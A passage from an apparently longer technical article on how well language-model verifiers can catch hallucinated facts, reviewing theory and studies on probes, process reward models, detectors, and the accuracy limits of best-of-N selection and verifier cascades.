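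A verifier that hasn't learned a fact can still assess whether a claim about it is plausible. It might reject 1730 as the opening date of a skyscraper but accept 1930, even if that is also wrong. The generator's training favours plausible text, so the false dates it writes tend to fall in the right decade. A plausibility check would therefore miss most of the errors that reach the verifier.

### The link between generating and classifying

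*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a mathematical version of this argument for base models, which have been trained only to predict a large body of text. It divides all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. It then turns the language model into a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.

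The test for this classifier is an even mixture of valid statements from the training distribution and errors picked uniformly at random. The result is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of the test mixture that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The term |V|/|E| is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the probability that they have in the training distribution.

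The inequality holds because each kind of misclassification leads to generated errors. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. If the classifier rejects valid statements, the model has given them too little probability. A calibrated model still gives statements below the threshold about the right total probability, so most of the probability missing from the valid ones goes to errors.

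A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If the classifier gets 30% of the mixture wrong and δ is 0.01, the model's error rate must be at least 2 × 0.30 − 0.005 − 0.01 = 58.5%.

### Facts that appear once in the training data

Birthdays are an example of what the paper calls arbitrary facts, because no pattern connects one person's birthday to another's. For facts like these, the paper relates the error rate to the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

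err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Suppose 20% of 100 million examples are birthdays that appear only once. For a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. With only a million examples, the third term is much larger and the bound falls to about 8%.

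Singletons matter because they indicate how many facts the training data lack. They needn't cause errors themselves, since a model could memorise a birthday it has seen once. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the probability that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear once, roughly a fifth of the birthday questions the model is later asked will be about people whose birthdays it has never seen, and it can only guess.

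The bound is also nearly the best possible. The paper describes an efficient algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about sr when N is large.

### What follows for a verifier

Suppose a verifier and its generator learned from the same text, which doesn't include a certain person's birthday. Neither model has any basis for preferring one of the 365 dates. If the generator guesses at random 100 times, coverage (the chance that at least one guess is right) is about 24%, but the date the verifier picks still has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Training the verifier on other people's labelled birthdays won't help, because they don't help predict this one.

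The inequality sets only a minimum for the rate of generated errors, so a model that generates many more can still be a good verifier. Suppose a model gives the right birthday a probability of 40% and spreads the other 60% evenly over the 364 wrong dates. It answers wrongly 60% of the time. Yet each wrong date has a probability of only 0.16%, below the threshold of 0.27%, so the classifier labels every date correctly.

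A low err_iiv also does not guarantee a useful verifier. The test mixture contains random errors, while a verifier in best-of-N selection is applied to errors that its generator is likely to make. A classifier could reject nearly all of the 364 wrong dates and still accept the wrong date that the generator usually writes.

The lower bound also applies only to calibrated models that must spread their probability over possible answers. A model that answered only from a fixed database and otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate. A verifier could similarly reject every claim it can't confirm, but it would also reject many true ones.

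*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a related problem, in which a detector learns from examples which statements are true. If all the examples are true statements, detecting hallucinations is as hard as identifying an unknown language from examples of its sentences, which is often impossible. If the examples also include false statements labelled as false, detection is always possible in the limit, meaning that the detector eventually stops making mistakes.

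This is consistent with the birthday example. The theorem's labelled list eventually includes every statement, including those about birthdays, with no limit on how long this takes. A real verifier trains on a finite list and then has to judge statements that weren't on it.

### Can a model recognise facts that it fails to produce?

The argument so far assumes that the verifier has not learned the fact. But a model may have learned a fact and still fail to write it, and then checking the fact could be easier than generating it.

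In *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (2023), Guan, Dodge and colleagues asked four models to write about topics from Wikipedia and had people check the results. FLAN-T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, was the least factual, and people judged only 10% of its sentences in the paragraph-writing task to be factual. But as a verifier, it was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all three sets of Wikipedia claims.

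That comparison gave the verifiers passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Without them, FLAN-T5 did much worse:

| Claims | Always answering "true" | FLAN-T5 without evidence | FLAN-T5 with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 51.7% | 74.4% | 93.8% |
| BoolQ-FV | 70.6% | 56.0% | 85.5% |
| FM2 | 49.4% | 59.5% | 82.0% |

When the model relied on memory, it did worse on BoolQ-FV than a rule that accepts every claim. Its success as a verifier therefore came largely from comparing a claim with a passage, which is more like checking a derivation than recalling a fact.

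In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested models' knowledge more directly. They used about 1,700 questions on who someone married, who made a product, which label an artist recorded for and who wrote a book. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and used a language model to mark them against the reference answer. If a model hadn't produced the reference answer, they added it to that model's answers.

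The researchers defined a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which a score ranks the correct answer higher. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer or of responding "True" when asked whether it is correct. For an internal score, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether an answer was correct from the model's hidden state (the numbers it computes while processing text).

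One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never wrote the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. The list had two correct and four incorrect answers, which made eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probability of writing each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, the "True" score did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

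The probe outperformed every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average relative advantage over the best external score was 40%, such as a rise from 0.50 to 0.70, and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the model never produced the reference answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe still ranked it above every incorrect answer.

### How much does this knowledge help selection?

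Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe as a verifier, choosing one answer from the 1,000 samples. The table gives the average accuracy for the three models:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer, taking the likeliest token each time | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
| Answer with the highest output probability | 22.3% |
| Answer with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added if missing | 32.0% |
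| Perfect selection from the samples | 44.3% |

Choosing answers with the probe raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over taking a single answer, while perfect selection would have raised it by 23. So models hold some knowledge that a verifier can use, but the probe failed to pick a correct answer nearly half the time when the samples included one. The researchers suggest that the correct answers it missed may have been lucky guesses, with no underlying knowledge for the probe to detect.

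Adding the missing reference answers would have gained another eight points. A better verifier alone can't achieve this gain, because the generator almost never writes those answers.

The questions in this study had short answers and no reasoning chains. In a chain, earlier facts might help the model produce a name it would otherwise miss. The researchers also didn't test larger models, because sampling and marking so many answers was expensive.

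### What do internal probes detect?

A probe may be detecting whether a statement is true, or only whether the model is recalling something it learned. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues for the second. Some hallucinations come from strong but misleading associations in the training data, and in the paper's experiments their hidden states largely overlapped with those of correct answers. If a model has firmly learned 1930 as the building's opening date, a probe may not flag the date as an error.

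This fits with the results from *Inside-Out*. A probe can help when the model has learned the right fact but usually writes something else, though it can't help much when the model has learned the wrong fact. A separate verifier that has learned the same wrong fact can also miss the error.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) likewise found that the signal depends on whether the model has learned the fact. The signal came from information passing from the question to the answer when the model had learned the fact, and from patterns in the model's own answer when it had not, as with facts about obscure people or places. A probe that relies on these patterns is again measuring something closer to plausibility than to truth.

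Probes also transfer poorly. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, partly confirmed earlier findings that hidden states encode truth. Many of those findings came from artificial statements, and the researchers had difficulty extending them to text written by language models. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared the internal signals of correctness for science questions, biology questions and common misconceptions. In two of three small models, these signals were almost unrelated, so a probe trained on one kind of question would be of little use for another. They also reported large gains from using such signals to choose answers, but the paper is listed elsewhere as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that a revision reached a less favourable conclusion.

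*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) provides a harder test, with questions about scientists that models often get wrong even when they can give the relevant facts when asked separately. On answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three detectors that read hidden states had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing, and detectors based on the model's uncertainty had 0.53 to 0.58. A checker given the scientists' full profiles found the errors easily, with an AUROC of 0.987.

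### Do verifiers trained on mathematics work in other subjects?

If checking facts requires knowledge that checking derivations doesn't, a process verifier trained on mathematics should do worse in law or history. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, tested several on MMLU-Pro, with up to 150 questions in each of 14 subjects. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the candidates. The table shows how many percentage points verifier-weighted voting gained over majority voting with 16 candidates:

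| Subject | Majority voting | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Biology | 75.38% | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Law | 35.93% | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| History | 49.20% | +0.67 | +0.20 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | −0.13 | +0.34 |

The gains were largest in subjects that involve calculation. With 150 questions, one question is worth about 0.67 points, so the Qwen verifier's gains in biology, law, history and philosophy each amount to less than one question.

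Missing knowledge is only one possible reason. Legal and historical arguments also look different from mathematical solutions, and a verifier may not have learned to apply what it knows to them. To address this, Zeng and colleagues trained a mathematics verifier further on 84,098 chains for 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions from all 14 subjects. In law, the new verifier, VersaPRM, improved on majority voting by 7.9%, while the Qwen verifier they tested (a different one from that in the table) improved on it by 1.3%. A few thousand questions can't have taught VersaPRM much law, so it probably learned to use knowledge it already had.

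Labelling these chains was difficult without the answers. Zeng and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and gave it definitions of good and bad steps and the reference answer. When they checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 83% of its "correct" labels and 70% of its "incorrect" ones. Without the definitions and the reference answer, agreement on the "correct" labels fell to 7%. They removed both at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the fall. The sample was also small, with only 30 chains in the "correct" group.

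Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared outcome and process verifiers across the same 14 subjects. They trained each kind in two versions, a score-only one and a generative one that wrote out its check before giving a score. In mathematics, score-only process verifiers beat score-only outcome verifiers, as in earlier work. Across all 14 subjects, the two score-only kinds did about equally well, generative process verifiers did worse, and generative outcome verifiers did best. On separate medical and legal exams, generative verifiers did much better than score-only ones.

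Lee and colleagues trace the process verifiers' weakness partly to longer chains. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps and rejects any chain with a rejected step. If its mistakes are independent, it accepts 90% of sound five-step chains but only 55% of sound 30-step chains. Process verifiers also tend to reject chains in which a mistake is later corrected. Noisy labels are another problem, because the step labels outside mathematics came from a language model.

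These results don't show that generative outcome verifiers are better at finding false facts. Lee and colleagues scored selection by the final answer, so accepting a chain like D would count as a success. Generative verifiers were also slower, taking about 0.057 seconds to score one chain, over 100 times as long as a verifier that returned only a score.

### Inferring which steps are true from the correct answer

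Veracity Search, from Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, finds false steps without step labels. It treats the truth of each step as a hidden variable that is either true or false. A chain with N steps then has 2^N possible sets of labels, and the method looks for the set that best explains the correct final answer. It scores each set by

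R(v) = P(v | x, z) · P(y* | x, z, v)

where x is the question, z is the chain, v is the set of labels and y* is the correct answer. The first factor is the probability that a language model gives to the labels, and the second is the probability that it gives to the correct answer after reading the chain with those labels.

The search works as follows:

1. It labels the steps one at a time, choosing whichever label gives the higher score so far.
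2. It picks a step at random and considers reversing its label.
3. It always accepts the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it accepts the change with a probability that depends on the size of the fall, so that it doesn't get stuck too early.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, usually making harmful changes less likely as it goes.

Candidate B's chain gives 1930, but the correct answer is 42. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the labels that mark every step true, but only 0.05 to the answer 42 given those labels. The score is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. Suppose it also assigns 0.2 to the labels that mark only the second date false, and 0.4 to 42 given those labels. That score is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which is higher, so the search marks the second date false.

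Veracity Search needs the correct final answer, so it can't choose among candidates on a new question. It also assumes that the right labels make the correct answer more likely. That assumption should fail for Candidate D, because two false dates already lead to the correct answer, 42, and marking them false could make it less likely.

The researchers tested the search on chains with known errors, most of which they had inserted themselves. The table gives the average share of steps that it labelled correctly, as a range across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The other methods asked the same models directly for the labels, again with the answer supplied:

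| Task | Other methods | Veracity Search |
|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA (logic about invented categories) | 38–69% | 91–96% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 50–70% | 61–75% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 50–70% | 84–94% |

The search did better on everyday facts than on arithmetic, although the difference between facts and derivations would suggest the opposite. Kim, Falet and colleagues explain that marking a true-or-false statement false also corrects it, whereas a calculation has to be redone before the model can use it. Knowing the right answer also makes facts much easier to check, because it is evidence of which ones are true.

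The researchers then trained a model to predict the labels found by the search from the question and chain alone, so that it wouldn't need the answer. On new ProntoQA problems, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen version labelled about 96% of steps correctly, compared with about 66% for the original model when it was simply asked to label them. But ProntoQA states all its rules in the question, so this test covers derivations. It doesn't show that the trained model could detect a false date without being given the answer.

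### Detectors that judge the answer instead of the reasoning

A detector can also appear to check a chain's reasoning when it mostly responds to the final answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with two changes that leave the reasoning intact. FORCE replaces the final answer with the correct one in a standard format, and REMOVE deletes the lines that state the answer. Each chain keeps its original label, so one that ended in a wrong answer still counts as wrong.

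For candidate B, FORCE would change the final answer from 41 to 42 but leave the false date in place. A detector that had found the false date should still give the chain a bad score.

The researchers applied the changes to chains from five models on four sets of problems: tracking objects as people swap them, graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics and causal claims. They compared seven existing detectors, which all examined ten sampled chains per question. Several detectors' scores moved far from their results on the original chains. The table shows the AUROC of three of them on chains from Gemma-3-27B, along with that of TRACT, a simple detector that the researchers built:

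| Detector | Object tracking: FORCE / REMOVE | GPQA Diamond: FORCE / REMOVE | MATH-500: FORCE / REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition of the same answer | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.61 |
| RACE | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.24 / 0.59 | 0.37 / 0.70 |
| TRACT | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.80 |

The first two detectors measure disagreement among answers, so they necessarily fell to 0.50 once every answer was the same. RACE is the more important case because it was designed to assess the reasoning. It combines the consistency of the chains, the uncertainty of the answers, and how well the chains fit the answers. With the correct answer forced onto the science chains, it scored 0.24, meaning it usually rated the wrong chains as more reliable than the right ones.

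FORCE is an imperfect test for a detector like RACE. Attaching the correct answer to a faulty chain creates a new mismatch between them, which could well change the score of a detector that looks for mismatches. But that mismatch should have made the faulty chains easier to detect, so it can't easily explain a score of 0.24.

TRACT uses no language model to judge the chains. It calculates 11 simple measures of their wording, such as whether words like "maybe" and "however" become more common, how much step length varies, and whether the sampled chains end up using the same vocabulary. It then combines the measures with fixed weights. TRACT had the highest score in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and problem set with FORCE, and in 14 with REMOVE. Its lowest score was 0.45, for Amazon's Nova Pro on object tracking.

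TRACT is stable partly by design, since it discards the lines that state the answer before it measures anything. Ignoring those lines also makes TRACT worse at predicting whether an answer is right. On the original chains from Nova Pro, it averaged 0.59, and combining it with the detector that counts repeated answers raised the average to 0.79.

Zollicoffer and colleagues note that TRACT doesn't check whether any step is correct. It looks for signs that the model is struggling, and a model that has firmly learned a false date may show none. If all ten chains wrongly stated without hesitation that the Empire State Building opened in 1930, TRACT would count their agreement in their favour.

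## How much can filtering with an imperfect verifier improve accuracy?

A verifier that accepts some wrong answers can still raise accuracy, as long as it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. If it rejects every candidate, the system can draw more. But drawing more candidates doesn't make up for a mediocre verifier, because the proportion of wrong answers among those it accepts stays the same.

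### The success formula

Suppose a system draws N candidates for a question and submits one at random from those the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the system gives no answer, which counts as a failure. Let p be the solve rate (the chance that a candidate is correct), t the true-accept rate and f the false-accept rate.

1. The chance that a candidate is correct and the verifier accepts it is a = tp.
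2. The chance that a candidate is wrong and the verifier accepts it is f(1 − p). The verifier therefore accepts a candidate with probability s = a + f(1 − p).
3. It rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − s)^N, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N.
4. An accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, however many others the verifier accepts.

Multiplying the last two results gives

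success = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. The formula also covers a system that draws up to N candidates one at a time and stops at the first one accepted. Iyengar (2026) proves the formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* and extends it to candidates from several generators. The proof assumes that the candidates for a question are independent, so it doesn't account for near-duplicates.

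The table shows two questions, both with t = 0.9. The first has p = 0.3 and f = 0.2, and the second has p = 0.1 and f = 0.8.

| Candidates | First question: coverage | First question: success | Second question: coverage | Second question: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 42.9% | 19% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 83% | 61.1% | 41% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 97% | 65.5% | 65% | 11.1% |
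| 100 | over 99.9% | 65.9% | over 99.9% | 11.1% |

On the first question, ten candidates nearly always include a correct one, but the system submits a correct one only 65.5% of the time. Generating 90 more candidates raises that rate by less than half a percentage point.

The second question is an example of a misconception that the generator and verifier share. Both have mostly learned, wrongly, that the Empire State Building opened in 1930, so the verifier accepts 80% of the wrong candidates. A random candidate is right 10% of the time, and filtering can raise that by only about one percentage point.

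With a single candidate, the verifier lowers accuracy on both questions, because it sometimes rejects a correct answer and the system has nothing else to submit. Iyengar found the same effect with a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. The agent's single attempts resolved 32.5% of the issues, but only 25.1% after a verifier had filtered them. The best policy was to use no verifier with one attempt, a lenient verifier with two, and a stricter verifier with four or more.

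The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. The odds that an accepted candidate is correct are

(p / (1 − p)) × (t / f)

On the first question, the verifier multiplies the 3 to 7 odds of a correct answer by 4.5, giving 13.5 to 7, or an accuracy ceiling of 65.9%. Halving the false-accept rate to 10% would raise the ceiling to 79%, while a perfect true-accept rate would raise it only to 68%. Reaching 99% would require a false-accept rate of about 0.4%, or about 0.1% on a question with a solve rate of 10%.

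### Why averages mislead

A developer usually knows a verifier's average rates over many questions. Suppose half the questions are like the first one above and half like the second. The average solve rate is then 20% and the average false-accept rate is 50%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a ceiling of 31%, but the average of the two questions' ceilings is 38.5%.

Averaging across questions can also make the ceiling look too high. Suppose a verifier has t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 on every question, and the generator solves half the questions 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. The ceilings for the two halves are 82% and 4%, which average 43%, but applying the formula to the average solve rate of 25.5% gives 61%.

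Estimating coverage from average accuracy can also overstate it. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the problems in a sample of 128 from MATH 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten candidates per problem would include a correct answer for 96% of the problems. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

The average of 38.5% for the mixture with the shared misconception is correct, but it doesn't describe either kind of question. More sampling would help a little on one kind and hardly at all on the other.

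### Why a weak generator can't always catch up

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) first stated this limit clearly in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. At the time, researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by trying again until an answer passed a check. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used each task's original unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and check the outputs, as the verifier. They then used the much larger test sets HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to judge whether a program was really correct.

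Some programs passed the original tests but failed the larger ones. For example, one task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. This share is one minus the precision ceiling, so it determines the highest accuracy a model can reach through repeated sampling. Some models' passing programs were correct less often than a single, unfiltered answer from GPT-4o, so those models couldn't match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts.

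Stroebl and colleagues call this share the false positive rate, which is easily confused with the false-accept rate, the share of *wrong* programs that pass. The two rates move in opposite directions. Iyengar calculated the false-accept rate for 17 models on HumanEval+ and found that it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that verifiers miss more of a stronger generator's errors.

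Both findings can hold at once. Suppose a weak model writes 1,000 programs and 10% are correct. About 14 of the 900 wrong programs (1.5%) pass the tests along with the 100 correct ones, so 12% of the passing programs are wrong. Now suppose a strong model writes 1,000 programs and 90% are correct. Of its 100 wrong programs, 31 pass, but they make up only 3% of the 931 that pass. The weak model has the lower ceiling because it makes many more mistakes, even though the tests catch nearly all of them.

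Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models also understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that happen to pass a few tests. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

Part of the problem is easier to fix for verifiers that return a score than for unit tests, which have no threshold to reset. Iyengar compared wrong answers by Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 still accepted more of them, which is what chance would give. The larger model's answers had scored higher whether they were right or wrong.

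### When wrong answers carry a cost

If a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, extra candidates never lower the success rate in the formula. In practice, a program with a hidden bug can do more harm than no program. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct answer a value of 1, each accepted wrong answer a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and no answer a value of 0. They drew 200 programs per task from each model and calculated the average reward for every number of attempts up to 200, without deducting anything for computation.

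With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero, so the system did best by never answering.

This happens because tasks differ in difficulty, even though every attempt at a given task has the same chance of success. A model solves the easy tasks in its first few attempts, so most of the tasks that need further attempts are hard, and an accepted answer to a hard task is more likely to be wrong.

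A simplified model in the paper makes this concrete. It uses values measured for Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval+. The model solves easy tasks, 58% of the total, with probability 0.87, and the remaining hard ones with probability 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The formula and these values give the following chances for each attempt, provided that the tests rejected all the earlier ones:

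| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Chance of an accepted correct program | Chance of an accepted wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| Second | 83% | 25.7% | 18.6% |
| Third | 97% | 15.2% | 21.2% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the second attempt is still worthwhile, since 25.7 is more than 18.6, but the third is not. If a wrong program does twice as much harm, the second attempt does more harm than good on average. If it does ten times as much, the first attempt does too.

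The right number of attempts depends on the application and the generator. The share of wrong answers rose steeply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. They checked short programs with human-written tests, which accepted some wrong answers but never rejected correct ones. A learned verifier would sometimes make both errors.

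### What selection achieves in practice

Iyengar used published samples and verdicts to compare several ways of choosing an answer. The simplest is majority voting, whose accuracy stayed near 43% on MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, reached 98%. More votes don't help on the remaining problems, where the most common answer is usually wrong.

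Language models acting as judges did better, but they missed many of the same mistakes. Of the 11,015 wrong answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave to MATH-500 problems, a third were accepted by at least six of eight judges. A randomly chosen judge, called once, accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. These are older models, and a current judge would probably catch more of Llama's errors.

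Choosing the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random accepted one changes the limit on accuracy. When N is large, accuracy depends only on the precision of the candidates with the very highest scores, rather than on that of all accepted candidates.

Suppose a verifier accepts 410 of 1,000 candidates, and 270 of those are correct. A random choice among the accepted candidates is then right 66% of the time. Fifty of the 410 receive the maximum score. If 45 of those are correct, choosing the top score is right about 90% of the time. But if the generator often makes a particular mistake to which the verifier gives the maximum score, perhaps only 20 of the 50 are correct, and accuracy falls towards 40% as the system draws more candidates.

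Iyengar's results show that a scoring method can select answers better than judges in one subject and worse in another. The scores came from Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, the top-scoring candidate was right 86–93% of the time, depending on the number of candidates, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call.

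Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from mixing candidates from two generators. On MATH, an even mix of candidates from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B added 1.6 percentage points, but it would have added 5 if the two models had failed independently.

Iyengar's practical proposal, SPLIT, starts with a small labelled pilot. A developer draws several candidates for each question in a set, marks them right or wrong and records the verifier's verdicts. SPLIT uses this data to estimate how the solve rate and the accept rates vary, then calculates which combination of generators, candidates and checks should work best within a budget. On new questions, the best version of SPLIT in each setting came within 0.8 points of the best combination in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting.

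SPLIT is better at comparing options than at forecasting accuracy. A simple curve fitted to the pilot gave better forecasts than SPLIT for coverage and for choosing the top score.

### When repeated judging lowers precision

Calling a judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors, but it makes any error the judge makes more than half the time nearly certain. If a judge accepts a particular wrong answer 75% of the time, a majority of many calls will almost always accept it.

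According to Iyengar, repeated judging lowers the precision ceiling if and only if it multiplies the false-accept rate by more than it multiplies the true-accept rate.

Suppose 40% of candidates are correct. The judge always accepts 90% of the correct ones and always rejects the other 10%, so repeated calls don't change its verdicts on correct candidates. Of the wrong candidates, 60% have a 75% chance of being accepted on each call, and the other 40% have a 5% chance. A single call accepts 47% of wrong candidates on average, which gives an accuracy ceiling of 56%. A majority vote over a very large number of calls accepts 60% of them, which lowers the ceiling to 50%.

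The result reverses if the judge is also inconsistent on correct answers. If it accepts each correct candidate 60% of the time, one call gives a ceiling of 46%. A majority vote over many calls accepts every correct candidate and 60% of the wrong ones, so the ceiling rises to 53%.

Real judges showed both patterns. The table compares one call with the majority of nine, where each call went to a random judge from the panel of eight:

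| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Change in acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Questions on which the ceiling fell or rose | fell on 61% | rose on 86% |
| Change in success | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

The drop in accuracy on MATH-500 was tiny, but the method also required nine calls instead of one. On GPQA, the gain grew with the number of candidates, from 1.2 points with four candidates to 4.8 points with 64.

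Averages can also mislead. On GPQA, the formula used with the judges' average rates predicted a gain of 10.0 points for 64 candidates, twice the actual gain. When Iyengar applied it to each pilot question separately and averaged the results, it predicted 4.6 points.

### Why later checks catch less

A stricter arrangement is a cascade, which returns an answer only if all k checks accept it. Unlike a majority vote, a cascade can't accept more wrong answers than a single check does. Han, whose test for correlated verdicts appears above, analysed cascades in a July 2026 paper.

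Each additional check removes a smaller share of the remaining errors, because the errors that survive the first check are mostly ones the verifier tends to miss. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 wrong candidates, and each check accepts each of 750 candidates with probability 0.1 and each of the other 250 with probability 0.9. The average false-accept rate is 30%, so on average 300 pass the first check, 225 of them from the group of 250. The second check leaves 210 and the third 183. If the checks were independent, each would accept 30% of the remaining errors, leaving 90 after the second and 27 after the third.

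In general, if α is a wrong candidate's chance of passing one check, and checks never reject a correct candidate, the reliability of what a cascade returns is

r = p / (p + (1 − p) × E[α^k])

where E[α^k] is the average over wrong candidates of the chance of passing all k checks. Han worked out an example in which half the candidates are correct at the start, the average of α is 0.3, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong candidate is also 0.3:

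| Checks | Reliability if checks were independent | Reliability with correlated checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

If the checks were independent, each one would remove 70% of the remaining errors. In the correlated example, once the cascade is long, removing about two-thirds of the remaining errors requires doubling the number of checks. After ten checks in this example, a developer who assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 3,000.

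Han tested the methods on simulated verdicts, using a chosen mathematical distribution for α, not on a real generator and verifier. The effect appears in the same direction whenever some errors are harder to catch than others, but its size depends on the distribution. Iyengar's panel suggests that errors can vary widely in how hard they are to catch, although its verdicts came from eight different judges and not from repeated calls to one.

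### The ceiling set by a blind spot

In Han's main example, every wrong candidate has some chance of failing a check, so reliability still creeps towards 100%. A true blind spot stops it earlier. Let w be the share of wrong candidates that the verifier always accepts. After enough checks, every other wrong candidate is gone. What remains are the correct candidates, a share p of the original total, and the undetectable errors, a share (1 − p)w. The highest possible reliability is therefore

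p / (p + (1 − p)w)

This is the same precision ceiling as before, with a true-accept rate of 1 and a false-accept rate of w, the share of wrong candidates that the verifier can't detect. If half the candidates are correct and w is 10%, reliability can't exceed 91%. If only a tenth are correct, it can't exceed 53%.

The size of a blind spot is hard to measure. Han simulated one verifier that always accepted a tenth of the wrong candidates and another that accepted the same tenth 97% of the time. The first verifier limits accuracy to 91%, while the second imposes no limit below 100%. The two produced almost identical data with five verdicts per candidate, but became distinguishable with 50.

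Real verifiers also reject some correct answers, and a longer cascade rejects more of them. In another of Han's examples, a check accepts 67% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones on average, but few correct candidates pass nearly every time. Reliability rises from 69% with one check to 79% with five, then falls to 62% with twenty, because by then the checks have rejected almost all the correct candidates while the most convincing wrong ones remain.

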